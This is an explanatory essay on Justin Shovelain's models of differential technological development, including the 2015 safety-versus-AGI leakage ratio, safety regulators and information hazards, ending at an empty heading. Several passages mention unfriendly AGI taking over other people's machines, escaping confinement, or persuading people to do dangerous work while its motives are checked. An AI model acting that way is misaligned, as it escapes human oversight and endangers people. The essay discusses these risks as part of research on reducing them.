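# Justin Shovelain on the order and speed of technological progress as a way to reduce existential risk

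## Where the idea comes from, and who Justin Shovelain is

Justin Shovelain is a researcher on existential risk and a co-founder of Convergence Analysis, a non-profit research group. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Since at least 2015, Shovelain has argued that the size of this risk depends on which technologies arrive first, and on how fast safety work advances compared with the work that makes dangerous technology possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed the underlying idea in 2002, calling it differential technological development, and by 2015 other writers had extended it to cover knowledge as well as technology.

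### Bostrom's proposal

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom starts from the premise that bans on technology are weak. If a technology is feasible and promises large profits, someone will probably build it. Some technologies need neither rare materials nor a big factory, and in a world with many independent powers and fairly little surveillance, a ban on them will be broken. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals can still work if a few firms cheat, but a ban on destructive microscopic robots that copy themselves in the wild has to hold completely, because a single violation could wipe out humanity.

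Governments and funders still have some influence over how fast each technology arrives, and perhaps over which arrives first. Bostrom therefore recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He offered this as an alternative to slowing all technology, according to the *Differential progress* entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Slowing all technology would also delay the protective ones.

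Biotechnology is the plainest example. Bostrom would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. Suppose two inventions are coming: a platform that can produce a vaccine against a new virus within weeks, and software that lets a small group design a dangerous pathogen. If the software comes ten years before the platform, the world has no defence for those ten years. Assuming, for illustration, a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, the risk over the decade is nearly 10 percent. If the platform comes first, the world avoids most of that risk, even though it ends up with the same two inventions.

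Some developments help attackers and defenders equally. Bostrom counts these as neutral for security, unless a country we consider responsible makes them, in which case they add to its lead over potential enemies. He also wants defences against hostile nanotechnology in place before many independent powers can attack with it, because a secret that many people share is very hard to contain.

In that paper, Bostrom advised hurrying the development of superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Superintelligence has dangers of its own, but he held that humanity would have to face them eventually anyway. If it came before nanotechnology, it could speed up the design of defences and so shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and adequate protection. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The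 main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology would make it much easier to upload human minds into computers, so someone who wants to reach superintelligence through uploading has a reason to want nanotechnology first.

This case for hurrying assumes that the dangers of superintelligence do not shrink while we wait. If extra years let researchers learn how to build it safely, the same principle of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones implies the opposite, that safety research should come before superintelligence. A planner applying the principle still has to judge which technologies are protective and which are dangerous.

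In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that even if everything that can be built will be built, it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and that funding decisions can change all of these. He is answering the objection that trying to influence technological progress is futile. The objection rests on what he calls the technological completion conjecture: as long as research does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The forum user james collected these passages in *Differential technological development* (2020).

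He also noticed that scientists raise the complaint against cuts to their funding and almost never against increases. Self-interest may explain that, but he offers another explanation too. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit B to the country that develops it and a larger harm H to the world at large. A country that expects someone else to build it anyway will treat H as fixed and take B, even if its leaders are largely altruistic. When several countries reason this way, the technology can arrive sooner than any of them wanted.

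### From technology to knowledge

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote about the possibility that AI could advance rapidly to superintelligence. They thought some of the protection would have to come from philosophy, because a good outcome seemed to require solving problems in decision theory (how an agent should choose) and value theory (what is worth wanting) before anyone built the first such AI. They recommended differential intellectual progress, which applies Bostrom's strategy to knowledge and understanding as well as to technology.

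Brian Tomasik extended the term in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). He suggested advancing philosophical sophistication, a cosmopolitan outlook and better social institutions, because fast technological development might produce extremely powerful tools before society knew how to use them. On this view, technology as a whole tends to raise risk, and wisdom has to catch up. Bostrom's original proposal ranks technologies against one another, so it can't be used to compare technology as a whole with wisdom.

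By 2020 people were using several of these terms loosely, and Michael Aird tried to sort them out in a post for Convergence Analysis that April. In his scheme, differential technological development is the narrowest term and covers technology in the ordinary sense. Differential intellectual progress includes that and such things as philosophical insights. Differential progress includes both, along with any other lasting change that raises or lowers risk, whether or not anyone has a new idea. Aird gives the example of democracy. Inventing it was an intellectual advance, but a country that adopts it after knowing about it for a century changes its politics without adding much to human knowledge.

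Aird concedes that the border is blurry. A new democracy, for example, still has to work out how to draw its constituencies. Bostrom's usage has blurred it further. The EA Forum entry notes that in publications from 2009 and 2019 he uses "technology" to include institutional designs, ideologies and concepts, which makes his term roughly equal to the broadest of Aird's three.

"Progress" here means any lasting change, good or bad, so the spread of nationalism could count as progress that raises risk. Aird lists economic growth as a possible example of both risk-raising and risk-reducing progress, because people disagree so much about its effect. He also distinguishes differential progress from doing good in general. Handing out bednets against malaria may be excellent for reasons unrelated to existential risk. Delaying a technology that carries a tiny risk and would make many living people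 better off would count as differential progress, but it might still be a mistake.

Aird notes that the idea can be hard to apply because it is often unclear in advance whether a technology will do more harm or more good. This is partly because later inventions can change how dangerous it is, and partly because many technologies can be used for both. The knowledge of viruses behind a vaccine platform, for example, may also help someone design a pathogen. He also tentatively suspects that speeding up protective work will often be better than slowing dangerous work. People like technology and research funding, so attempts to cut them meet more resistance, and bans on lines of research seem to him to have a mixed record.

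### Direction against speed

All of this assumes that it is worth choosing between kinds of progress. Many people disagree, for a respectable reason. Technological, economic and social progress have gone together with much better lives and a greater ability to cope with trouble. If that pattern holds, speeding up progress in general is very valuable, and sorting inventions into safe and dangerous is a distraction.

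Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in a 2014 essay, *On Progress and Prosperity*, which *Differential technological development* quotes at length. He accepts the historical record, and he thinks faster growth should be an overwhelming concern for anyone who cares only about the next few generations. He disagrees about the very long run. He argues that material progress must level off long before human society ends, because the universe holds limited resources. Distant descendants will then live in a world where progress has little left to add, no matter which century it reached that point. If someone had replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been far more pleasant to live through, and afterwards the same history would have unfolded a hundred years early.

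A permanent disaster would be different, since it would change the long run. Christiano argues that people create nearly all the problems that could do this, and that these problems arrive with technology. Faster progress lets people solve them sooner, but it also brings them on at almost the same rate. In the vaccine case, moving both inventions forward by a decade still leaves ten years without a defense. The outcome depends on whether people gain the ability to solve such problems faster than they gain the ability to create them. He considers differential intellectual progress about ten times as important as intellectual progress overall.

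Natural dangers such as asteroid strikes arise regardless of technological progress, but a more advanced society would be better able to deflect an asteroid. Christiano put the combined yearly chance of such events, including a visit from aliens, below 0.01 percent. Over a thousand years that could add up to nearly 10 percent, but bringing progress forward by one year removes only about one year's share of the risk, so the benefit is small unless the true yearly chance is much higher.

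A harder difficulty is that "faster" can mean two things. If every invention arrives ten years earlier, the gap between threat and defence stays the same. If all research runs twice as fast, the gap halves, and so does the time in which disaster can strike. Bostrom relied on this second effect when he argued that superintelligence would shorten the dangerous period for nanotechnology. Christiano's reply works well against the first kind of speed, but against the second it needs a further claim, for instance that a world moving twice as fast also has twice as many accidents a year, or has less time to notice which defences it lacks.

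Enthusiasts for progress also doubt that anyone can steer it. Asterisk's *The EA-Progress Studies War Is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue* describes a common reaction among them to plans for the far future, which is that nobody knows what it holds, let alone how to influence it in a controlled way. When there are too many unknowns, they would rather not give probabilities. Christiano's reasoning does not resolve this doubt. If people can choose the direction of progress, the choice probably matters more than the speed, but a research funder who cannot tell a protective project from a dangerous one cannot act on that. The case for differential progress is therefore strongest where the two are easy to tell apart, as with a vaccine and a weapon, and weaker where they are more alike.

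### The terms for AI

In AI they resemble each other a good deal. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the intellectual tasks a human can. Older writing, including some of Shovelain's, divides AGI into friendly AI, whose values humans would favour, and unfriendly AI, whose values they would not. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its purpose.

Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted work on AI safety to outpace work on AI capabilities, so that the first superhuman AIs would be safe. *Differential intellectual progress*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this debate has taken place, explains most clearly why the order matters. Building a friendly AI requires both AGI research and a theory of how to make an AGI friendly, whereas an unfriendly one can come from AGI research alone. A faster chip or a better algorithm helps with building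 either kind, but an unfriendly AI then needs less further work. Capabilities research on its own thus tends to raise the risk, even though no friendly AI is possible without it.

The LessWrong entry lists cheaper computing, more efficient algorithms, larger datasets and advances in neuroscience as developments that increase the danger. Cheap computing makes it more likely that someone will reach AGI by brute force without understanding the result. The entry also lists developments that improve safety: computer security, which would make it harder for an AGI to take over other people's machines; physical and built-in means of confining an AGI; and research into giving it friendly goals.

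A list like this sorts whole fields, but a single project can belong on both sides of it. For example, someone who studies how to give an AGI friendly goals may learn something about how to build one. In 2015 Shovelain proposed handling such cases by comparing how much safety research a project yields with how much AGI research it yields.

### Shovelain and Convergence Analysis

Shovelain says on LessWrong that he has a master's degree in computer science and bachelor's degrees in computer science, mathematics and physics. Over about sixteen years he has worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI; the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches methods of reasoning; EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conference series; and Founders Fund, a venture capital firm. He says his work has included strategy, fundraising,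 teaching, cognitive enhancement and AI safety research.

Convergence Analysis came after the 2015 proposal. When it announced itself as an institute in March 2024, it traced its origin to a collaboration between Shovelain and David Kristoffersson that ran from 2017 to 2021. The two published some of their findings on the EA Forum and LessWrong and advised outside groups such as Lionheart Ventures. They called their work strategy research, meaning basic research into how to reduce existential risk, drawing on fields from philosophy to computer science. The group expanded its team from 2021 to 2023 and relaunched with ten people and a programme closer to current policy, including studies of how AI might develop and detailed analyses of proposed regulations. Kristoffersson is its chief executive.

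The posts on Shovelain's profile cover much more than the order of technologies. Several from the spring of 2020 concern the Covid-19 pandemic, and two from 2022 and 2025 deal with Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people aim at it. The posts most relevant here date from early 2020 to May 2025. The first are about "safety regulators", his term for things that control the harmful effects of other things, and the last is about AI arms races. Colleagues co-wrote much of this work or wrote it up from his ideas, and his part varies. In the 2020 post on the three terms, Aird thanks him and Kristoffersson for comments on a draft.

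## 2015: a test for whether safety research helps or harms

Shovelain and Ozzie Gooen posted their proposal, *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (FAI is short for friendly AI), on LessWrong in June 2015. They believe that people will probably build an unfriendly AGI unless they first learn how to make a friendly one, and that people are much further from learning this than from learning how to build AGI at all. They cite Bostrom and researchers at MIRI for both beliefs. Safety researchers therefore have to produce a great deal in a short time without teaching the rest of the world how to build AGI. If a friendly AI is ten times as hard to understand as AGI, a safety paper that also contains 0.3 of a paper's worth of AGI research probably makes an unfriendly AI more likely.

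### The friendliness and leakage ratios

Gooen and Shovelain's first model assumes that people still need F units of safety research before they can build a friendly AI, and G units of AGI research before they can build an unfriendly one. They don't define a unit precisely, but they treat the two kinds of research as directly comparable. The model also assumes that whichever total researchers complete first determines whether the AI that gets built is friendly or unfriendly.

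For the world as a whole, the friendliness ratio is F/G. For a single project, it is the safety research the project yields per unit of AGI research. The leakage ratio turns this upside down and gives the AGI research a project produces per unit of safety research. In this model a project helps only if

safety output / AGI output > F / G

which is the same as saying that its leakage ratio must be below G/F.

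In the paper's main example, F is 2,000 and G is 200, so the friendliness ratio is 10 and a project's leakage ratio must be below 0.1 to pass the test. An organisation is choosing among three projects. A rat simulation has a leakage ratio of 0.17, a mathematics paper 0.09, and technical advocacy for friendly AI 0.07. The simulation fails, even though it produces some safety research, and the other two pass.

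The paper leaves out the algebra that explains this threshold. A project that yields f units of safety research and g units of AGI research leaves F − f and G − g still to do. The new ratio, (F − f)/(G − g), is lower than F/G exactly when f/g is higher than F/G. If the mathematics paper yields 11 units of safety research and 1 of AGI research, the world's ratio falls from 10 to about 9.995. If the rat simulation yields 6 and 1, the ratio rises to about 10.02, so later researchers have to produce more safety research for each unit of AGI research.

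The ratio of safety research to AGI research that a project needs to pass depends heavily on the two totals. With 2,000 units of safety research left and only 20 of AGI research, the ratio is 100, so a paper with 20 units of safety research and 1 of AGI research still makes matters worse. A commenter on LessWrong described the opposite extreme, in which one key insight might make friendly AI so easy that anyone who had it would build a friendly AI, because doing so would take almost no extra work. Without the insight, people could still reach AGI by combining many ad hoc tricks. F, the safety research left, could then be smaller than G, the AGI research left. If F were 50 and G 200, a project could leak almost four units of AGI research for each unit of safety research and still pass.

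### What a safety venture would have to produce

The second model is about a group that wants to make sure the first AGI is friendly. Gooen and Shovelain call this group an FAI venture, and it can be several organisations working together. Each year the venture produces fᵢ units of safety research and leaks gᵢ units of AGI research, while everyone else produces fₑ and gₑ. The model adds two assumptions to the first three, that these rates stay fairly constant and that the venture and the outside world don't affect each other's rates.

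The world then completes the safety research after F/(fᵢ + fₑ) years and the AGI research after G/(gᵢ + gₑ) years. The venture needs the first date to come before the second:

F / (fᵢ + fₑ) < G / (gᵢ + gₑ)

Multiplying out and solving for the venture's own safety research gives

fᵢ > (F/G)gᵢ + (F/G)gₑ − fₑ

The last two terms add up to the outside world's own shortfall in safety research, which is the least the venture must produce if it leaks nothing. The first term is the additional safety research needed to offset leakage. With a friendliness ratio of 10, each leaked unit requires ten more units of safety research.

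Gooen and Shovelain work through an example in which outside safety research is negligible, and they call the resulting numbers "a bit depressing". A venture that leaks nothing has to produce ten times as much safety research as the world produces AGI research. With a leakage ratio of 0.05, which comfortably passes the first model's test, that multiple rises to twenty.

Suppose the outside world also does safety research, producing 20 units of it and 10 units of AGI research a year, while F stays at 2,000 and G at 200. The venture then needs to produce more than 80 units of safety research a year, even with no leakage. Above that level, the amount of leakage it can tolerate depends on its size.

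| Venture's safety research per year | AGI research it leaks must stay below | Leakage ratio must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 160 | 8 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 32 | 0.08 |
| 800 | 72 | 0.09 |

A venture producing 100 units a year thus has a limit of 0.02, and the mathematics paper that passed earlier would be far too leaky for such a venture. The limit approaches 0.1 as the venture grows but never reaches it, because the venture has to make up for everyone else's AGI research as well as its own.

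Delay makes this harder. If nobody starts a venture for ten years, 1,800 units of safety research and 100 of AGI research remain. A project's leakage must then stay below 0.056, and a new venture needs at least 160 units a year, twice the earlier minimum. After fifteen years, the leakage limit falls to 0.029 and the minimum rises to 320 units a year. Gooen and Shovelain warn that if safety research takes too long, the acceptable leakage may become so low that researchers can hardly produce anything new safely.

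Changing what outsiders do helps a lot. One commenter suggested that making AI researchers more aware of the danger would increase G. Another replied that G is the amount of research left to do, which awareness wouldn't change, and that awareness would instead change the yearly rates. The first commenter agreed. In the illustration, persuading outsiders to move one unit a year from AGI research to safety research lowers the venture's minimum from 80 to 69. Aird noted that people resist cuts to research, but in this model, with a ratio of 10, slowing outside AGI research by one unit helps as much as adding ten units of safety research.

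Gooen and Shovelain also give reasons for hope. F may turn out to be surprisingly low or G surprisingly high. AGI research may already have reached diminishing returns, so that a unit of safety research takes less effort. Leakage matters only if it reaches the group that eventually builds AGI, so safety organisations could share risky results only among themselves. Findings may also spread slowly if researchers in the two fields read different journals. They add that technology companies do much of the hard AI work privately, but this is less reassuring because a company that publishes nothing can still reach the threshold itself.

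### When the test and the calendar disagree

The first model's test can reject a project that brings safety closer in time. The following example is again not from the paper. With the same outside rates and no project, the world finishes the AGI research in 20 years and the safety research in 100, a gap of 80 years. A project that yields 20 units of safety research and 5 of AGI research has a friendliness ratio of 4, below the required 10, so it fails the test.

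After the project, the remaining 1,980 units of safety research would take 99 years, and the remaining 195 units of AGI research would take 19.5 years. The gap has shrunk from 80 years to 79.5. But to finish the safety research before AGI arrives, the world would now have to produce about 101.5 units a year (1,980 units in 19.5 years), up from 100 before the project.

Which of these matters depends on what happens when AGI arrives. If people survive its arrival but then live through a dangerous period without adequate protection, as in the vaccine example, a shorter gap reduces their exposure, so the project is worthwhile. If the first AGI permanently determines the outcome, cutting the gap from 80 years to 79.5 achieves nothing. The only hope then is to finish safety research before AGI arrives, and the project has made that harder.

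The gap shrinks whenever a project's ratio of safety research to AGI research is higher than the outside world's, which here is 2 to 1. A later commenter on the paper recommended this comparison for people who have no idea what F/G is. Suppose instead that the world produces, and will keep producing, 2 units of safety research for every 3 of AGI research. A project that yields 3 units of safety research and 4 of AGI research has a higher ratio, and the commenter counts it as beneficial because it could change the outcome of a close race.

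In a close race, 20.2 units of safety research and 30 of AGI research might remain, with the world producing 2 and 3 units a year, respectively. AGI research would finish in 10 years and safety research in 10.1, just too late. After the project, AGI research would take about 8.67 years and safety research about 8.6, so safety research would finish first. In such a race F/G is almost the same as the world's average, so both tests give the same answer.

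The two rules disagree when one side is far ahead, and in those cases a small project doesn't change the winner. For someone who expects research rates to stay as they are, the commenter's rule is the better guide, since it is right in the only cases where a small project could change the winner. Gooen and Shovelain's test suits people who hope that a large safety effort will make the race close. In the illustration, that means raising safety research from 20 units a year to 100. The world's average would then be 10 to 1, and a project at 4 to 1 would lower that average.

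### Objections in the comments

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher who commented as jessicat, saw the work differently. She thought safety researchers were trying to reduce friendly AI to an AGI problem, which means finding a design that would be friendly given enough ordinary AI capability. Her example was a proposal by Christiano for automating philosophical reflection, which developers might be able to implement with reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by reward. She wasn't sure the proposal worked, but if it did, every advance in reinforcement learning would help to build a friendly AI, and the model's assumption that such advances are purely harmful would be wrong. She also thought finding the reduction would probably take less work than solving AGI.

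One of the authors replied that F is the research needed to find such a reduction. If finding it is easy, F is small and leakage hardly matters. If the design needs further capabilities, F includes the work on those too. Taylor accepted that the framework could represent her view, but only if the research was split into two stages. In the first, researchers look for the reduction, which is a fairly small task with little leakage. In the second, they build the capabilities that the friendly design needs, and she expected an unfriendly AI to need fewer. If an unfriendly AI takes 50 more units of AGI research and the friendly one takes 60, every unit in this stage counts towards both, so researchers will be able to build the unfriendly AI first, no matter how fast they work.

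Under the model's third assumption, that world is lost. Taylor proposed that researchers develop the capabilities in secret and not run an unfriendly AI in the meantime, even though they could. The author found this prospect frightening. He thought knowledge of how to build an AGI would be among the most dangerous secrets ever, and he doubted that anyone could keep it for more than about 20 years. He thought the world was more likely to complete the safety research first than a private group was to reach AGI first and hide it long enough, but he considered both unlikely. He advised starting with projects that produce a lot of safety research and little that needs hiding.

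In the same exchange he called the third assumption the most controversial in the paper and said he hoped it was false. If people have a long time to work with an AGI as it develops and can make it friendly along the way, he wrote, "then this model isn't very useful". Another commenter thought a softer version of the assumption would still be dangerous. The commenter thought an AI was very unlikely to reach world-destroying power within moments, but that checking its motives could take a human team weeks, months or years, and in that time it might well become able to get people to do dangerous work for it. On that view, people can do only limited work after AGI arrives, and most of F still has to come first.

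Taylor also objected that some advances have to come one after another, so doubling the number of researchers in a given year does not double the progress. The author answered that the units measure the significance of results, not effort. That is a fair reading of the first model, but the second is entirely about the venture's yearly output, which its members can't always raise by hiring.

*a note about differential technological development*, a later post, turns this into a general objection to ratio arguments. Suppose AGI is 26 years away, and safety requires both 900 researcher-years of work that many people can do at once and 25 years of steps that must be done in order. A project that completes all 900 researcher-years but brings AGI two years closer has an excellent ratio, but it leaves only 24 years for the steps that take 25. The author thinks most research defended by its ratio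 is like this project, including much of what people at the large AI companies do. He is more favourable towards some theoretical work that might also advance capabilities, because he considers theory the slow part. If he is right, a safety researcher needs to know which kind of safety work is limiting progress before a ratio is useful.

The bluntest complaints were about measurement. One commenter called the mathematics ornamental because the paper doesn't estimate any real leakage ratio. Another compared it to a video game in which players collect research points. This critic said that real research depends on a few key insights, some of which AGI and friendly AI probably share, and that nobody knows how to quantify F or G.

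A defender replied that the model allows for shared insights, because the same result can count towards both totals. He likened the dispute to arguments over the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several factors, some of them almost unknown. He argued that this model, like the equation, raises questions people had not been asking, and he suggested some: which AGI research depends on safety research, whether safety and performance have conflicted in past technologies, and how the Manhattan Project judged its progress against rival programmes. One of the authors agreed that the theory would be much more useful once somebody had estimated some leakage ratios. The paper lists uncertainty and growing returns to research among the things a better version should include.

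The defence works for F and G as questions, but it is weaker on whether research can be added up at all. If a design needs two insights and neither is useful alone, the first has no fixed value in units, because its value depends on whether anyone finds the second. For this reason, a 2023 post, *some background for reasoning about dual use alignment*, replaces the totals with a tree of technologies in which each discovery makes others easier. Some branches end in a safe superintelligence and others in a dangerous one. For example, a method that keeps AI systems reliable on unfamiliar inputs may be a step towards a safe design, but someone else may use it to extend an AI's abilities to new fields. The post's author says the tree is largely a reaction to single ratios like the one in the 2015 paper, which could summarise his decisions but did not help him lay out the reasoning behind them.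 A commenter replied that the ratios come from an underlying causal structure, part of which a tree captures.

### A ratio without a pass mark

Another 2023 post, *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, returns to a single ratio, this time between how much a technique shortens the time until advanced AI and how much it improves the chance of a good outcome. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. People had argued over whether RLHF was safety work or capabilities work. The author says it is both, but that its ratio is poor because it helps a lot with the kind of good behaviour a commercial product needs and much less with stopping a superintelligence from killing everyone.

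Measuring time directly accounts for safety research that speeds up outside AGI research, an effect that Gooen and Shovelain's fifth assumption excludes from the 2015 model. For example, if RLHF makes AI products more profitable and the profits pay for more AGI research, outside research speeds up. In the earlier illustration, a safety result that raised outside AGI research from 10 units a year to 11 would require the venture to produce 10 more units a year, even if the result itself contained no AGI research.

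The 2023 ratio, however, has no threshold for passing. A commenter on the post said the 2015 paper goes further because it considers the research that remains. Under the 2015 test, a project with 4 units of safety research per unit of AGI research fails when F is 2,000 and G is 200, but passes when F is 600 and G is still 200. In both cases, the 2023 ratio would rank the project below one at 6 to 1 and above one at 3 to 1, but it wouldn't show whether the project should go ahead.

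That leaves room for wishful thinking. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* predicts that people who join an AI company to work on safety will usually look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for something just good enough to defend to their acquaintances. It favors sending people who have many ideas and drop them easily over people attached to one big idea, because those with many ideas can choose the project with the best ratio. A pass mark would make a weak project harder to defend, but only among people who already agreed on F and G.

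## 2020: what to build first, and who should learn of it

*Safety regulators* (Shovelain, 2020), a post Shovelain wrote alone in January 2020, lists five ways people had framed differential technological development. Some compared rates of progress, and some compared amounts of remaining work, as he and Gooen had done in 2015. Others looked at correlations, for example by trying to keep the ability to do harm away from people who want to do it. Others advised building safe technology before unsafe technology, and there were occasional niche analyses. He had seen little on how one technology can cancel another's harms, so he wrote about that.

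Shovelain uses "capacity" to mean anything that changes the world or lets us change it, such as a technology, a resource or a plan. A safety regulator is a capacity that controls the harmful effects of another capacity. The term covers things like fuses and insulation, not government agencies.

### Building the safeguard first

Shovelain describes four stages of control, using electricity as his example. In the first stage, people can't generate it. In the second, they can occasionally produce a spark but don't know how to use it. In the third, they can bring electricity into their homes, but it sometimes electrocutes someone or starts a fire. In the fourth, they have insulation and fuses, which prevent most of the harm. He worries that a very powerful technology could do so much damage in the second and third stages that it outweighs everything people gain from it, including in the fourth.

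Ideally, people would compare whole plans, since the value of building something now depends on what they build afterwards. Shovelain thinks this is hard to do and suggests a simpler rule, that each new capacity should improve matters as soon as people start using it. A capacity is "available" if they could start using it immediately. It is "unlocked" if it is also safe and beneficial to use, given the other technology that exists at the time. Mains electricity without fuses is available but not unlocked. The procedure is then:

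1. If a capacity is unlocked, build it.
2. If it isn't, either build a safety regulator for it first, provided the regulator is itself unlocked, or choose a different capacity.
3. Repeat, because everything people build can unlock something else.

He applies this to nuclear chain reactions, in which each atom that splits makes others split. People already had access to radioactivity, so they could study how to control a chain reaction. They worked this out by experiment and calculation, which made controlled chain reactions possible, and then used them.

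The example covers accidents better than misuse. An operator who can control a chain reaction can prevent a runaway one, but reactors also produce plutonium, which people can use in bombs. To count as unlocked in Shovelain's sense, a reactor would also need something that keeps its plutonium out of weapons.

Shovelain admits that the rule has several limits. People can't use it to choose between two unlocked capacities, so they need some other way to decide. A capacity may be good for a while and become harmful if others don't follow in time, or it may stop being safe because of something people build later. A locked capacity may also be worth building if its regulator will arrive before the harm does.

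People following the rule can also miss a plan that is worse at first but better later. Suppose one plan brings two gains of 3 units each, while another loses 2 units and then gains 15. The second plan gains more overall, 13 units against 6, but nobody following the rule would start it. This fault is serious when people can recover from the early loss, but it matters less when the first step risks extinction, because there may then be no later gain. To work out better sequences, Shovelain suggests starting from TWEAK, a planning program from earlier AI research.

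Readers of the LessWrong copy of *Safety regulators* raised two other problems. One was how anyone would know which regulators to build, since people usually learn this from the harm they suffer in the second and third stages. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, calls this kind of learning a safety loop. His example is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three crashed in the first year, the Comet never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft. The loop works well when the harm to customers is immediate and obvious, but badly when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread over many people. An existential catastrophe is the worst case because nobody can learn from it afterwards, so people would have to work out which regulators to build from theory or from smaller accidents.

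The other reader asked which part of a bridge is the safety regulator, since a bridge that gets more people across alive is both better and safer. This objection is less damaging to the idea, because builders already have good reason to provide safety when it is part of making the product work. The rule is most useful where they lack that reason.

### A map with two distances

In February 2020, Shovelain and Kristoffersson proposed a map to help people judge how close they are to disaster, which the rule about what order to build things in doesn't do. The map appeared in *State Space of X-Risk Trajectories* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Shovelain developed the core ideas, and Kristoffersson led the writing with his help.

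The map is a graph that shows the world as a point. In the AI example, the horizontal axis gives the world's distance from an unfriendly AI and the vertical axis its distance from a friendly one. As technology advances, the world probably moves closer to one or both. When either distance falls below zero, the outcome is permanent. The two distances correspond to G and F in the 2015 model, the amounts of AGI research and safety research left to do.

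Kristoffersson and Shovelain hope the map will help researchers find out where they disagree. Suppose two people agree that friendly AI is 100 units away, and that the world moves 2 units a year towards it and 1 unit a year towards unfriendly AI. They also agree that a proposed safety programme would raise the 2 units to 8 without speeding up progress towards unfriendly AI, so that friendly AI would take 12.5 years. But one thinks unfriendly AI is 8 units away and the other thinks it is 20. The first therefore expects friendly AI to arrive four and a half years after unfriendly AI, and the second expects it to arrive seven and a half years before. Arguing about the programme won't settle this, because they disagree only about how far away unfriendly AI is now.

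Nobody knows either distance, so the full model replaces the point with a probability distribution that drifts and spreads out over time. This makes the 2015 test harder to apply. If friendly AI is 100 units away and unfriendly AI is equally likely to be 5 or 15 units away, the average distance of 10 gives a required ratio of 10 to 1. A project that yields 12 units of safety research per unit of AGI research passes. But if the true distance is 5, the required ratio is 20 to 1 and the project does harm. The world may also move in sudden jumps when somebody has an important insight, as critics of the 2015 paper pointed out.

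One commenter used the map to propose a funding policy. If friendly AI is 100 units away and unfriendly AI is 10, a government could refuse to fund any project whose ratio of friendly to unfriendly progress is below 10. This is the 2015 test, and someone replied by pointing to the earlier paper. The commenter also proposed a new condition, that the government refuse any project with a 1 percent or higher chance of moving the world 10 units towards unfriendly AI, the whole remaining distance. Suppose a project yields 30 units of safety research and usually leaks half a unit, but has a 2 percent chance of leaking 10. Its average leakage is about 0.7 units, so its ratio is above 40 and it passes the first condition. It rightly fails the second, because a good average doesn't help once an unfriendly AI has arrived.

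The commenter doubted that a government could enforce such a policy while China, the United States and the European Union compete. Researchers could still use it to assess themselves, but they should allow for their own optimism about their projects.

Kristoffersson and Shovelain don't settle on a unit of distance. They suggest work hours, bits of information, computing time, calendar time or probability, and think using several measures together might be better. The choice can change which projects pass. If 20,000 researcher-years of safety work and 10,000 of AGI work remain, the ratio is 2. If 400 people do the safety work and 1,000 do the AGI work, the same distances are 50 years and 10 years, and the ratio is 5. A project whose ratio is 3 passes by the first measure and fails by the second, unless somebody also converts its output into years. Kristoffersson and Shovelain concede that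 the model won't do much good until people calibrate it or combine it with more applied work.

### Whether to pursue, share or withhold

Much of what leaks from a research project is knowledge, so researchers can reduce leakage by choosing what to study and what to publish. Shovelain and Andrés Gómez Emilsson made this point in an earlier post, *Why Care About Meme Hazards and Thoughts on How to Handle Them*. They used the 2015 ratio argument, supposing that a friendly AI is 100 times as hard to build as an unfriendly one.

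They also warned that ideas change as they spread. People tend to pass on versions that are simpler, more striking and more exaggerated than the original. For example, a researcher may describe a dangerous technique with careful warnings, and readers may repeat it without them.

Shovelain and his colleagues developed this advice for Convergence Analysis in *Information hazards: why you should care and what you can do* (February 2020). An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. They wrote mainly for people who work on advanced technologies or catastrophic risks. They didn't want anyone to worry about every fact, so they suggested asking how potent and how rare the information is. Potency means how many people it could affect, how strongly and for how long. Rarity depends on whether others already know it or will soon discover it.

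Information about what somebody had for breakfast isn't potent, so there is no need to worry about sharing it. The fact that nuclear weapons are possible is extremely potent, but everyone knows it, so hiding it now would achieve nothing and it makes more sense to control nuclear materials. A new way to engineer a virus may be both potent and rare, in which case whoever finds it should think carefully before telling anyone.

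Shovelain and his colleagues list possible responses, roughly from the mildest to the most drastic. A researcher may decide that the risk is low and publish, or may finish the work and wait before sharing it. Publishing only part of a result is safer if nobody can reconstruct the rest from it. The researcher could also tell only a few people, who can give a second opinion or start building defences. For the most dangerous information, a researcher might abandon the work, watch for others approaching the same discovery, and try to steer them away from it. They give little guidance on which response suits which case.

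In June 2020, Convergence Analysis published another post on downside risks, the possible bad effects of well-meant actions. It covers adding up an action's expected benefits and harms, including an allowance for harms nobody has thought of, and rejecting the action if the total is negative. For instance, a virus study with an expected benefit of 10 units and a foreseeable harm of 8 looks worthwhile, but an allowance of 3 for unforeseen harm would rule it out, so most of the dispute would be about the size of the allowance.

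A commenter on the February post suggested a more practical procedure from Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher. In a 2017 podcast, Critch advised anyone with a possibly dangerous idea to ask three trusted people who reason well about extinction risk, and then to tell more people gradually, as software companies do when they test a new feature on a few users first. He thought even a 1 percent chance that an idea could threaten humanity was enough reason to do this. If 100 people each release an idea with an independent 1 percent chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one of the ideas causes it is about 63 percent.

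### Who receives the knowledge

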